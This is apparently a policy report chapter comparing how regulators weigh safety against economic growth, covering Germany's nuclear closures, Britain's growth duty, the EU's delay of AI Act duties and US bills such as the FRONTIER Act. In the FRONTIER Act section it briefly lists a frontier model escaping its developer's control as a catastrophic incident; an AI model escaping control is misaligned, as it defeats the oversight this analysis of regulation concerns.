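Germany responded to Fukushima by closing eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and closed the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what the first closures cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict each power plant's output from conditions such as electricity demand, then used it to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

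Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and his colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 draft had put it at $12 billion a year, with about 1,100 extra deaths annually. These differences show how sensitive the estimate is to the assumptions, but the costs far exceeded the benefits in every version.

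A rough calculation supports them. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents of this severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, eight reactors have a 0.08 percent chance of such an accident each year. If an accident would cost €500 billion, closing them prevents an expected loss of €0.4 billion a year. For the prevented loss to match even the low estimate of €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost €3.75 trillion, nearly as much as Germany produces in a year.

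Someone who doubts that the average safety record applies to German reactors could reach a different figure, but those reactors were probably safer than average, which would weaken the case for closing them. A better objection is that the model assumes wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the phase-out. If the phase-out won political support for building them faster, it prevented some pollution that the study doesn't count. The EU also caps carbon emissions from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany may have forced cuts elsewhere, although those cuts would not have helped the people who breathed the soot. The deaths resulted from closing reactors while coal plants with spare capacity stayed open, and Germany could have closed coal plants first.

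Elected politicians ordered Germany's phase-out, and in Japan the government, local officials and a new safety agency all kept reactors closed, so neither case shows what a cautious regulator does with a narrow mandate. The studies are evidence that stopping a technology can kill people, and that the number of deaths depends on what replaces it. Any deaths from a pause on AI training would more likely come from delayed treatments than from a dirtier substitute.

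A legislature can correct for one-sided blame without telling a safety agency to promote the industry. It could require the agency to count the deaths caused by delay and by whatever people use instead, as well as those caused by the industry itself. The agency would still have the single goal of saving lives, and could approve the reactor that saves 19 people a year without considering anyone's profits. It might still undercount the deaths it causes by refusing, for the reasons Biber gives, so a separate office would be better placed to estimate them, as it would be to estimate job losses.

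## Britain's duty on regulators to consider economic growth

Since 2017, most of Britain's national regulators, including those for workplace safety, medicines and nuclear plants, have had a legal duty to consider economic growth. Ministers now want to strengthen this duty. The United States, by contrast, removed its nuclear and aviation regulators' duty to promote their industries, at least for a time.

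### What section 108 requires

The growth duty is in section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*. Anyone exercising a listed regulatory function must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider how acting only when needed, and proportionately, would help growth. According to the official notes to the Act, a review had found that regulators tended to treat growth as subsidiary to their statutory duties. Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy, thought the clause was probably the most important in the bill, according to Hansard (2014).

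A regulator that must have regard to growth has to consider it properly before deciding, but does not have to achieve it. In *Baker v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a similar duty, to have "due regard" to racial equality, was not a duty to achieve a result, and that the decision-maker could decide how much weight to give it. A regulator could therefore lose in court if it never considered growth, but its decision would be hard to challenge if it considered growth and put safety first.

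Ministers may issue guidance on the duty, and regulators must also have regard to this guidance. Under the current version, the UK government's *Growth Duty* (2024), a regulator can depart from the guidance if other considerations outweigh it, but should record its reasons. Regulators should consider growth across the whole British economy over the medium to long term, not only in the industry they regulate. The guidance lists seven drivers of growth, including innovation, investment, skills and environmental sustainability. This list is so broad that a regulator could describe almost any sensible decision as good for growth.

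The guidance plays down conflict between growth and protection, saying that in many cases there is none because healthy people are more productive and confident consumers try new products. When the two do conflict, the regulator must strike the balance itself and may decide that its other duties take precedence. The duty's purpose is not to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections", but the guidance doesn't specify which protections are necessary. Most practically, it allows a regulator to use the growth duty to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that it would otherwise have discounted. American courts have had to decide statute by statute whether the EPA may consider cost, while section 108 settles much of that question for all the British regulators listed under the duty.

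Ministers decide which functions the duty covers, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. They added the communications, energy and water regulators (Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat) in May 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth Duty* page. The duty does not cover local authorities, devolved functions or the conduct of court cases. The law firm Bates Wells notes that it also excludes Ofcom's online safety work, so ministers can exempt one safety task and leave the rest of an agency covered.

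The government is not sure which regulators the duty covers. The business department gave the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, a list of 62 regulators for its investigation *Regulating for growth* (2026). Ten of them replied that the duty did not apply to them, and one no longer existed.

### The financial regulators' secondary objective

Two financial regulators have a different and stronger duty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers and the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both a secondary objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the British economy, particularly its financial sector, and its growth in the medium to long term. Each reports every year on what it has done to advance this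 objective.

Section 108 only requires a regulator to consider growth, whereas the FCA and the PRA must, so far as reasonably possible, act in a way that advances it. Growth is their secondary objective, and they may advance it only while pursuing their main objectives, so it matters when there are several ways to meet the main ones. The duty is therefore close to a duty to choose the least costly way of reaching a set level of safety.

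However, the set level is not very firm. The FCA's main objectives include securing "an appropriate degree of protection for consumers", and the FCA itself decides what is appropriate. If it decides that slightly less protection would still be appropriate, it can do more for growth while still putting its main objectives first.

### A mortgage rule under both duties

The National Audit Office uses mortgages to illustrate the trade-off. If the FCA relaxes the rules on whether borrowers can afford their loans, more people can buy homes, but more may lose them and house prices may rise. The table uses invented figures to compare the FCA's position with that of an imaginary mortgage regulator under section 108.

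| Change to the rules | Extra buyers a year | Extra repossessions a year | Section 108 | Secondary objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask borrowers for fewer documents | 10,000 | 0 | Regulator must consider growth, but may refuse | Regulator should agree unless it has a good reason not to |
| Test borrowers against a smaller rise in interest rates | 40,000 | 400 | Regulator may agree if protection is still sufficient | Regulator should agree if protection is still appropriate |
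| Abolish affordability checks | 100,000 | 10,000 | Regulator should refuse | Regulator must refuse |

Growth can change the outcome in the first two rows. In the first row, cutting paperwork harms nobody, so the FCA would have to explain in its annual report why it had rejected the benefit, while the other regulator could keep the old forms after an honest discussion. In the second row, one extra buyer in every hundred loses their home. A regulator that considers this acceptable may count growth in favour of the change. If it considers 400 repossessions too many, growth makes no difference under either law. Neither the laws nor ministers have set an acceptable number of repossessions.

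### Evidence that decisions changed

The National Audit Office surveyed 56 regulators in the summer of 2025, and 40 of them reported doing something differently because of the growth duty. Twenty-four had discussed it at a board meeting, and fourteen had changed their criteria for decisions or their internal reporting. Only five had changed a regulatory decision, and three had stopped an activity. The auditors did not check these answers, and regulators had some reason to exaggerate, since ministers were pressing them to support growth.

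In the largest example, Ofgem told the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid. The duty had applied to Ofgem only since May 2024, and Ofgem had other reasons to want a bigger grid, such as connecting clean power. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, built an online tool that writes privacy notices for small organisations, and estimates that it saved businesses £2.9 million in 2024–25. The tool is useful, but it required no sacrifice of privacy, so it is weak evidence of what a regulator does when growth and protection conflict.

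The National Audit Office could not conclude whether the duty had materially affected growth, because the government does not have the data. Better evidence would require regular reports from regulators. Ministers have had the power to demand these since 2016 but have never used it. When the business department asked for voluntary returns in 2024, 18 of about 60 regulators sent one. The Civil Aviation Authority is an exception and has published a separate growth report every year since 2023.

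Financial regulators provide clearer examples than any the National Audit Office gives under section 108. In two cases, they cited growth as a reason for reducing or delaying protection. In July 2024 the FCA rewrote its rules for companies listed on the stock exchange, dropping some shareholder votes on large deals. It acknowledged that the new rules allowed more risk and argued that the economy needed this to grow. In January 2025 the PRA delayed new international capital rules for banks, known as Basel 3.1, until January 2027, citing competitiveness and growth as well as uncertainty about when the United States would adopt the rules.

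Even so, the new objective may not have caused these decisions. A government-commissioned review had called for looser listing rules in 2021, two years before the act, and the PRA made its decision in consultation with the Treasury. The PRA also thinks its proposal to scrap 37 reporting forms would save banks about £26 million a year, but it barely used those forms.

In its June 2025 report, *Growing pains: clarity and culture change required*, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee criticised both regulators for a culture of risk aversion. Peers debated the report the following March (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2026). In May 2026 the Treasury announced that it would shorten the legal deadline for authorising a new firm from six months to four when the application is complete (Regulation Tomorrow, *HMT response to financial services growth and competitiveness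 strategy cross cutting reforms*, 2026). Ministers evidently did not trust the growth objective alone to speed up the regulators. A deadline is also far easier to check than the objective, but there is a danger, familiar from the theory of competing goals, that staff will favour speed over careful vetting.

### Pressure from ministers

Ministers can push regulators to support growth even without a statutory duty. The Competition and Markets Authority is not subject to the growth duty, but in January 2025 the government replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's British business because it wanted the authority to do more for growth. The same month, in reply to the prime minister's request for ideas, the FCA offered to look again at its mortgage rules and asked the government to agree on how much failure to tolerate. In March it reminded lenders that they could test borrowers more flexibly.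 Any estimate of the effect of the FCA's growth objective would have to separate it from the effect of the prime minister's request.

The Treasury's action plan of March 2025 promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25 percent, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of the Parliament. It also included 60 pledges from leading regulators, about half of which were already in place or announced. By July 2026 the government had identified £2 billion of net yearly savings and delivered about £1.5 billion of them, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026).

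The target covers only the cost of showing compliance. It includes a landlord's bill for an energy certificate but not the insulation needed to earn it. It would likewise include an AI developer's safety paperwork but not a training run the developer had to cancel. A government could therefore hit the target while the total cost of regulation rose. The National Audit Office found that about two-thirds of the planned laws for which departments had estimated costs would leave businesses worse off.

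Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in June 2026 that the Treasury did not know what risks it expected regulators to take, or how taking them would raise GDP. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* sets out the government's reply, in which it agreed to give regulators clearer instructions. The government also described a planned Regulating for Growth Bill, which would require certain regulators to promote growth actively alongside their core work and to report on it. Ministers would issue statutory "steers" on how to handle trade-offs.

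The government promised a stronger duty in autumn 2025, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *The government announces stronger duty for regulators to prioritise growth alongside accountability* (2025), and put the bill in the King's Speech in May 2026. Ministers have in mind bodies including the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*. The Treasury presents the bill as building on the "success" of the financial regulators' objective, but the Lords committee's report suggests that this description is too favourable.

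It is uncertain how much a stronger duty would change. *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, a sceptical commentary from Long Finance, says officials once tried to count the legal duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, and gave up at 400. It argues that most regulators could do little more for growth unless Parliament also changed their other duties. The head of the medicines regulator has told members of the House of Lords much the same about his own agency. The steers could matter more than the duty, because a minister could use them to decide how much extra risk the public should bear.

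### Explaining costs, and answering for failures

The case for the duty is that regulators would otherwise ignore costs that fall on other people. In its *Impact Assessment* (2015), the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills argued that some regulators took too little account of the economic consequences of their actions. In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), Kingman and Vadera argue that departments across government face constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services and never appear in a department's budget.

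Unlike section 108, their remedy would have the government measure the full cost of regulation, including the cost of compliance, and stop the total from rising. A regulator can comply with section 108 without publishing an estimate of what its decision will cost. The FCA is more open mainly because a separate law makes it publish a cost-benefit analysis with most of its proposed rules. A duty to estimate costs would do more to make regulators explain them than a duty to have regard to growth.

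Opponents fear that the duty gives companies a new argument for weaker rules. Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental groups, objected to its extension to Ofwat in 2024, when the public was angry with water companies about sewage. Companies lobbied regulators long before 2017, but now they can also threaten to sue a regulator for failing to consider growth. The trade association for large technology companies complained instead to peers that regulators could describe whatever they would have done anyway as good for growth, in which case the duty would mostly produce paperwork.

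Before 2008 the FCA's predecessor had to consider the UK's competitive position. After the financial crisis, the Treasury attributed some of the lax supervision to excessive concern for competitiveness, and Parliament left the requirement out when it replaced the regulator in 2012. In 2023 Parliament brought it back in a stronger form. The old requirement was probably not the decisive cause of the failure, since regulators in countries without one missed many of the same risks.

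The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, is a more serious warning. The public inquiry found in 2024 that the government's drive to cut regulation had so dominated the housing department that the department ignored or delayed action on matters affecting the safety of life. The growth duty had been in force for only eleven weeks when the fire happened and was not to blame. The inquiry described pressure from ministers, and regulators have faced the same kind of pressure since 2024. The current target for cutting administrative costs excludes building safety rules because the government is reviewing its guidance on them in response to the inquiry.

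If a regulator relaxed a rule today to help growth and people died, it could cite the growth duty, and ministers could reply that the guidance left an independent regulator to balance growth against safety. Specific steers from ministers would make blame easier to assign. A minister who had written that 400 more repossessions were acceptable could hardly accuse the FCA of recklessness. But politicians have little to gain from writing such things down, and a vague steer to be bolder would put pressure on the regulator and still leave it with most of the blame.

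### AI regulation in Britain

Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models with their developers' cooperation, and it cannot block a release or order a pause. It also has no economic duties, because Section 108 applies only to functions that come from legislation and that ministers have listed, and no act of Parliament sets out the institute's functions. It can therefore report that a model is dangerous without considering growth.

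Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, and the government's instructions to them are mostly about adoption. The July 2026 progress report includes work by the Health and Safety Executive to explain how safety law applies to AI and robots, so that businesses can innovate with more certainty, and work by Ofgem to connect data centres to the grid faster. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* that the planned bill would let ministers temporarily relax rules so that companies can test AI products. One use of this power would be an "AI Growth Lab" for products that current regulation holds back.

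John Healey, the Chancellor, expects these testing powers to be ready in 2027. He has also told the government to accept more risk where caution delays progress, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). His examples of excessive caution were a slow railway project and the five years it took to require microchips in pet cats. Those examples don't show how much risk to accept from a model that might cause a catastrophe, though few people would object to more speed in the cases he chose.

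A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but the government has not introduced one. If the government does, it will have to decide whether the new regulator should consider growth. It could leave the regulator off the section 108 list, as it did with Ofcom's online safety work. A listed regulator could still order a pause if it had considered whether the pause was necessary and proportionate. The guidance might help the regulator justify a pause, because a catastrophe would damage growth in the medium to long term.

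A secondary objective like the FCA's would narrow the regulator's choice. If halting only the largest training runs would be as safe as halting all of them, the regulator would have to prefer the smaller halt. The objective's reference to international competitiveness would cause more trouble. Most frontier models come from American companies, so a British regulator acting alone would mainly be deciding whether people in Britain could use a model that was on sale elsewhere. Companies would argue that Britain was falling behind, as Salvini did in Italy. They could also cite the PRA, which delayed its safety rules to see what the Americans would do.

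## The European Union's postponement of AI Act duties

In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the safety duties in its AI Act, partly to save companies money. Its legislators made that decision themselves, whereas Britain's growth duty leaves regulators to balance growth against protection case by case. The EU delayed its rules and let AI development continue, so the postponement provides little evidence about what an AI pause would cost, but better evidence about who should make such trade-offs.

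### What the act is for, and what it can stop

The AI Act became law in August 2024. *Article 1*, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists the Act's aims without ranking them: to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation.

Most of the act's duties concern high-risk AI systems, which either serve sensitive purposes that the act lists, such as sorting job applicants, or are safety components of products such as lifts. Before selling one, a company must check its training data, arrange for human oversight and show that the system meets the act's requirements. General-purpose models have separate rules, the strictest of which cover models with systemic risk. The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations,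 a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could suspend a product but probably could not halt training.

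National authorities supervise most AI systems. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a risky system breaks the act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country. Under Article 82, an authority must also act against a high-risk system that complies with the act but still endangers people. The Commission then decides whether the authority's measure was justified.

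The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gave the Commission's AI Office similar powers over AI in the largest online platforms and, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### How far authorities may consider economic effects

None of these powers requires an authority to consider jobs, growth or competitiveness. But authorities must act proportionately, as Italy's data protection authority had to when it suspended ChatGPT. So an authority would have to consider what a recall would cost the company, and could probably consider the cost to a hospital that relied on the system.

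*Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), a provision of EU product law, also requires an authority to state the exact grounds for any order. Springlex's *Article 94* (2024) shows that developers of general-purpose models also have the right to be told the grounds. The American drilling moratorium lost its first court challenge largely because the government had not explained why it chose that depth and duration.

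The act is more open about economics when it deals with small firms. Governments must consider a small firm's "economic viability" when imposing penalties, and the amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms. Small firms may also use simpler paperwork. These provisions lower the cost of reaching the required level of safety, but small firms' systems must still be as safe as anyone else's.

Each member state must also set up a regulatory sandbox, alone or with others, by August 2027. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. It is partly meant to speed up access to the market, so an authority might help launch a product that it later has to police. The AI Office may now run a sandbox too. This work looks small beside enforcement, since the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the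 office would need 50 more people for enforcement and three for the sandbox. The office's place within the Commission is a greater risk, because the Commission also runs a strategy to get European businesses to adopt AI.

### From the Draghi report to the amendment

In a 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and that heavy regulation was part of the reason. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act's main duties. That September Draghi called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until policymakers understood their drawbacks.

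The Commission responded in November with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) describes the package as an answer to calls for faster productivity growth. The part on AI, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would have started the high-risk duties once the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or on a final date if that came first.

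Consumer groups, trade unions and other organisations had already warned the Commission against lowering protection. Some standards bodies argued that a slowdown would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the Commission for presenting substantive changes as technical ones without properly assessing their effects, which might itself breach the principle of proportionality. Skiotytė, in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a parliamentary committee, also distinguished cuts in paperwork from changes to safeguards. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society, however, supported the core aims, according to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

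Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, replaced the Commission's trigger with fixed dates. Duties for the listed sensitive uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and matter most for catastrophic risk. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

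Under the delay, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A system meant for use by a public authority must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements. The delay also weakens authorities' powers to restrict AI. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, authorities may act against any AI system that presents a risk, but Article 79 lets them order a withdrawal only after finding a breach, and a company can't breach the high-risk duties until they apply.

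### Late standards and competitiveness

Technical standards specify how a company can meet a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy. A company may comply without them, but it then has to work out what the law requires and may have to pay an outside assessor. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the standards in May 2023, but the organisations missed the deadline of August 2025. Many governments also failed to name their supervisory authorities on time.

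The amendment's preamble justifies the delay on these grounds. It mentions competitiveness when explaining a different measure, a request for standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. In the Commission's consultation, AI developers most often named the lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle.

The two reasons support different policies. If the problem is late standards, a delay lets companies reach the same level of safety at lower cost, and it should end soon after the standards arrive. The Commission's trigger suited that purpose. If the duties themselves make European companies less competitive, standards will only partly solve the problem, and legislators have to decide how much protection to give up. Fixed dates fit either reason. They give companies certainty, but they keep the duties suspended even if the standards come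 early.

Preparations were late partly because some national governments had missed their own deadline. Those governments then voted in the Council to postpone the deadlines for others. By then, the lack of standards and authorities made the original date hard to defend, so they did not have to decide whether competitiveness justified weaker protection.

### What the savings estimate includes

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the whole package would save up to €5 billion by 2029. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a figure of about €6 billion in the supporting documents. The AI changes account for €297 million to €433 million of the savings each year.

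| Change the Commission proposed | Estimated saving a year | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | €222.75 million | Kept a lighter duty |
| Delay the high-risk duties | €68 million to €204 million | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | Adopted, with exceptions |
| Give mid-sized firms some of small firms' privileges | €2.5 million | Adopted |
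| Stop registering systems exempted from the high-risk rules | €148,500 | Kept, with less information required |

More than half of the total came from the first change, which the legislators softened. The figure for that change was also little more than a guess, since the Commission's staff assumed that the duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000 a year.

The staff based their estimate of the saving from the delay on the Commission's 2021 forecast that the high-risk duties would cost companies €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification. They also used a survey that drew 44 responses from companies that had pledged to comply early. Of the respondents, 20 percent expected compliance to cost at least 80 percent more without standards, 13 percent expected it to cost 50 to 80 percent more, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent more. The other 40 percent gave no figure.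 The staff put the average increase at 34 percent and applied it to the forecast, which gave an estimated saving of €68 million to €204 million.

The average expected increase is 34 percent if each range is represented by its midpoint, the top group counts as exactly 80 percent, and companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase. Without the companies that gave no figure, the average is 57 percent and the saving is €113 million to €340 million. The survey's percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 respondents, so the estimate seems to depend on nine or 18 answers, from companies that stood to gain from a delay. The staff acknowledged that no reliable figures for compliance costs existed.

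The Commission's calculation covers only the extra cost of working without standards. It leaves out the ordinary cost of compliance, which companies also avoid during the delay, and any gain in investment or growth, so it does not estimate the benefit to competitiveness. The Commission also listed the saving as annual, although it ends when standards arrive. The saving comes to at most about €270 million over the 16 months by which the first duties were postponed.

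The staff discussed the harm from delay in a few paragraphs and did not quantify it. They accepted that benefits to society and to fundamental rights might arrive later, and judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely expensive. They expected no change in safety because the requirements would stay the same, but this overlooks any injuries that the requirements would have prevented in the meantime. The Delors Centre called the savings calculation "one-sided", which is fair.

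A full estimate would have been difficult to produce, but a break-even figure would not have been. If an unfair hiring or lending system costs each person it wrongly rejects €5,000, between 13,600 and 40,800 such rejections a year would cancel out the delay's estimated saving. Legislators could have asked experts whether the duties were likely to prevent that many. Instead, they had to weigh a precise-looking saving against a harm described only in words, much like readers of the EPA's recent analyses of air pollution.

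### Whether legislators should make the trade-off

Elected legislators can settle the conflict between safety and growth in public, so that regulators can keep to safety. The Omnibus shows some advantages of this. The AI Office did not have to weigh protection against growth, and no authority had to leave a duty in law while quietly not enforcing it. Critics could read the proposal and its calculations before the vote. Legislators could also combine measures in a way no regulator could, delaying some duties while adding a ban and strengthening enforcement.

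They also changed the proposal. They kept the duties on staff training and registration, and gave existing AI systems four extra months instead of six to start marking the content they generate. Companies had complained about all three requirements, so the companies did not get everything they wanted.

But how informative a public vote is depends on the evidence behind it, and legislators had no estimate of the harm from delay. They also settled the details with the Commission in closed meetings. They had been no more careful when they passed the original act. They added the duty to train staff during negotiations, after the Commission had finished its cost assessment, so nobody had estimated what that duty would cost. If legislators are to make these decisions, an official body needs to estimate both the cost of the duties and the harm from delaying them, including for late changes.

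Lobbying is a further difficulty. The cost of a safety duty falls on companies that know about it and can organise, while most of the people it protects, such as job applicants whom a hiring system would later reject, don't yet know who they are and so can't campaign. A regulator with a narrow safety mandate can refuse to hear arguments about competitiveness, whereas legislators are supposed to listen to them. Once legislators have moved a deadline, companies may also expect them to move it again. That penalises firms that prepared on time. The problem would be worse in a pause, because a developer might work on getting the pause lifted instead of meeting the conditions for restarting.

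### When a decision cannot wait

The EU moved quickly by its own standards. Negotiations began on 26 March, shortly after Parliament had voted on its position, and the two sides agreed on most of the text within about three weeks (Council of the European Union, 2026). Parliament adopted the final version on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* noted that publication came at the last minute. The amendment took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission proposed it and six days before the duties it postponed were due to start.

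At that pace, legislators could not decide in time whether to suspend a dangerous model. An authority acting under Article 79 can give a company no more than three working weeks to comply, and an emergency might leave only hours. A law to compensate workers would also arrive late if nobody drafted it until the pause began, since 250 days is nearly twice as long as the formal drilling moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico. Legislatures can act faster when they agree. In March 2020 the EU took less than three weeks to pass a law redirecting funds to the pandemic response, but almost nobody opposed that law, while a pause on AI would have powerful opponents from the first day.

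Legislators can still settle much of the trade-off in advance. They could state whether an emergency order may take economic loss into account, fund compensation before anyone needs it, and require their own approval for any pause longer than a set number of months. The regulator would then consider only safety when deciding on the first weeks of a pause. The default if the legislature misses its deadline would matter a great deal. If the pause ended automatically, opponents could end it just by delaying the vote. If it continued, supporters could extend it by delaying the vote, and companies would bear the cost of a decision that no elected body had made.

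## Three US bills and the economic duties they would give an AI regulator

Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, so it can still decide what a regulator may consider before stopping a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in September. In October, Politico published a third bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. None has become law. The two introduced bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

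### Routine assessments that count benefits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has one test for routine assessments and another for emergencies, and only the routine test mentions a model's benefits. The bill would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, this verifier would report whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill counts this risk as acceptable when a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh it, given the probability and size of each.

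The bill does not define benefits. A verifier could count extra output, new medicines or the developer's own profits, over one year or twenty. To get a licence, a verifier must submit its methods to the department, which must find them adequate. The licensing rules cover technical qualifications and independence from the AI industry, but do not require a verifier to have anyone who can estimate economic effects. Two verifiers could therefore value the same model very differently, and a developer could hire the more generous one. The department can revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved fails the test, which gives verifiers a reason to be careful about risk, but they face no similar penalty for underestimating benefits.

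The test also compares total benefits with total risk, which makes it easy to pass. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits and an expected loss of $100 million, and a $1 million safeguard would remove that loss. The safeguard is worth buying, but the benefits outweigh the risk even without it, so on a literal reading the developer could leave it out.

A developer that fails the test may face little penalty. It has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. The bill imposes fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding information or failing to respond, but it does not list failing the test as a violation. The department could still write rules on when a developer must correct a problem.

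### Emergency orders that do not

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk, foreseeable and material, that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The Secretary does not have to consider the model's benefits or the cost of suspending it.

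Property damage does not include a fall in the value of shares. If a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of data and took $5 billion off the victim's market value, only the $200 million would count, and the attack would fall short of the threshold unless it also hurt enough people. The exclusion applies only to the harm a model might do, so it does not settle how the Secretary should treat shareholders' losses from an emergency order.

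The Secretary could begin with a provisional order of at most 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Without a renewal, the two orders could last 135 days in total, almost exactly as long as the formal drilling moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico.

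The Secretary must also lift any part of an order as soon as lifting it would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If only a model's answers about biology were dangerous, the company could demand to be allowed to sell the rest of the service. This comes close to a duty to choose the least costly means, and would have required the kind of narrower measure that Judge Feldman thought Salazar should have considered in 2010. But it limits only how much the Secretary restricts, so if two restrictions were equally safe, the Secretary could still choose the one that cost customers far more.

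A company that disobeyed an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day. A successful model could earn more than that, so the more effective deterrent is probably the prison term of up to ten years for people who wilfully break an order.

The bill requires reports to Congress on safety incidents, the market for verifiers and the use of emergency powers. These reports don't have to cover jobs, investment or output, and the bill offers no compensation to developers, customers or workers. Of the four duties, it gives private verifiers a duty to weigh benefits and the Secretary something like a duty to choose the least costly means, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the economic effects of an order or pay for them.

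### The same models under both tests

The table applies the two tests to three imaginary models, each worth $50 billion over the next year.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model helps cause an attack that year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths in an attack | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Expected loss, at $10 million a life | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion |
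| Routine assessment | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Emergency order | Allowed if the risk is "material" | Allowed | Allowed if the risk is "material" |

Model B passes the routine assessment because its benefits are ten times its expected loss. But the Secretary could still suspend it, because few people would call a one in 20 chance of 10,000 deaths immaterial.

The Secretary might not hear about Model B in time. A verifier must refer a model for an emergency order within 72 hours if the model fails the benefits test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Model B passes that test, so the verifier doesn't have to refer it. The Secretary can act without a referral, but a model's large benefits could still keep the government from learning of a danger that would justify an order.

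Models A and C have the same chance of causing an attack, and the bill doesn't specify whether a risk becomes more material when more people would die. Under US securities law, whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size, and a court might apply the same test here. If the Secretary looked only at probability and thought one in 1,000 was too low to be material, Model C would stay on sale even though its expected loss was twice its benefits.

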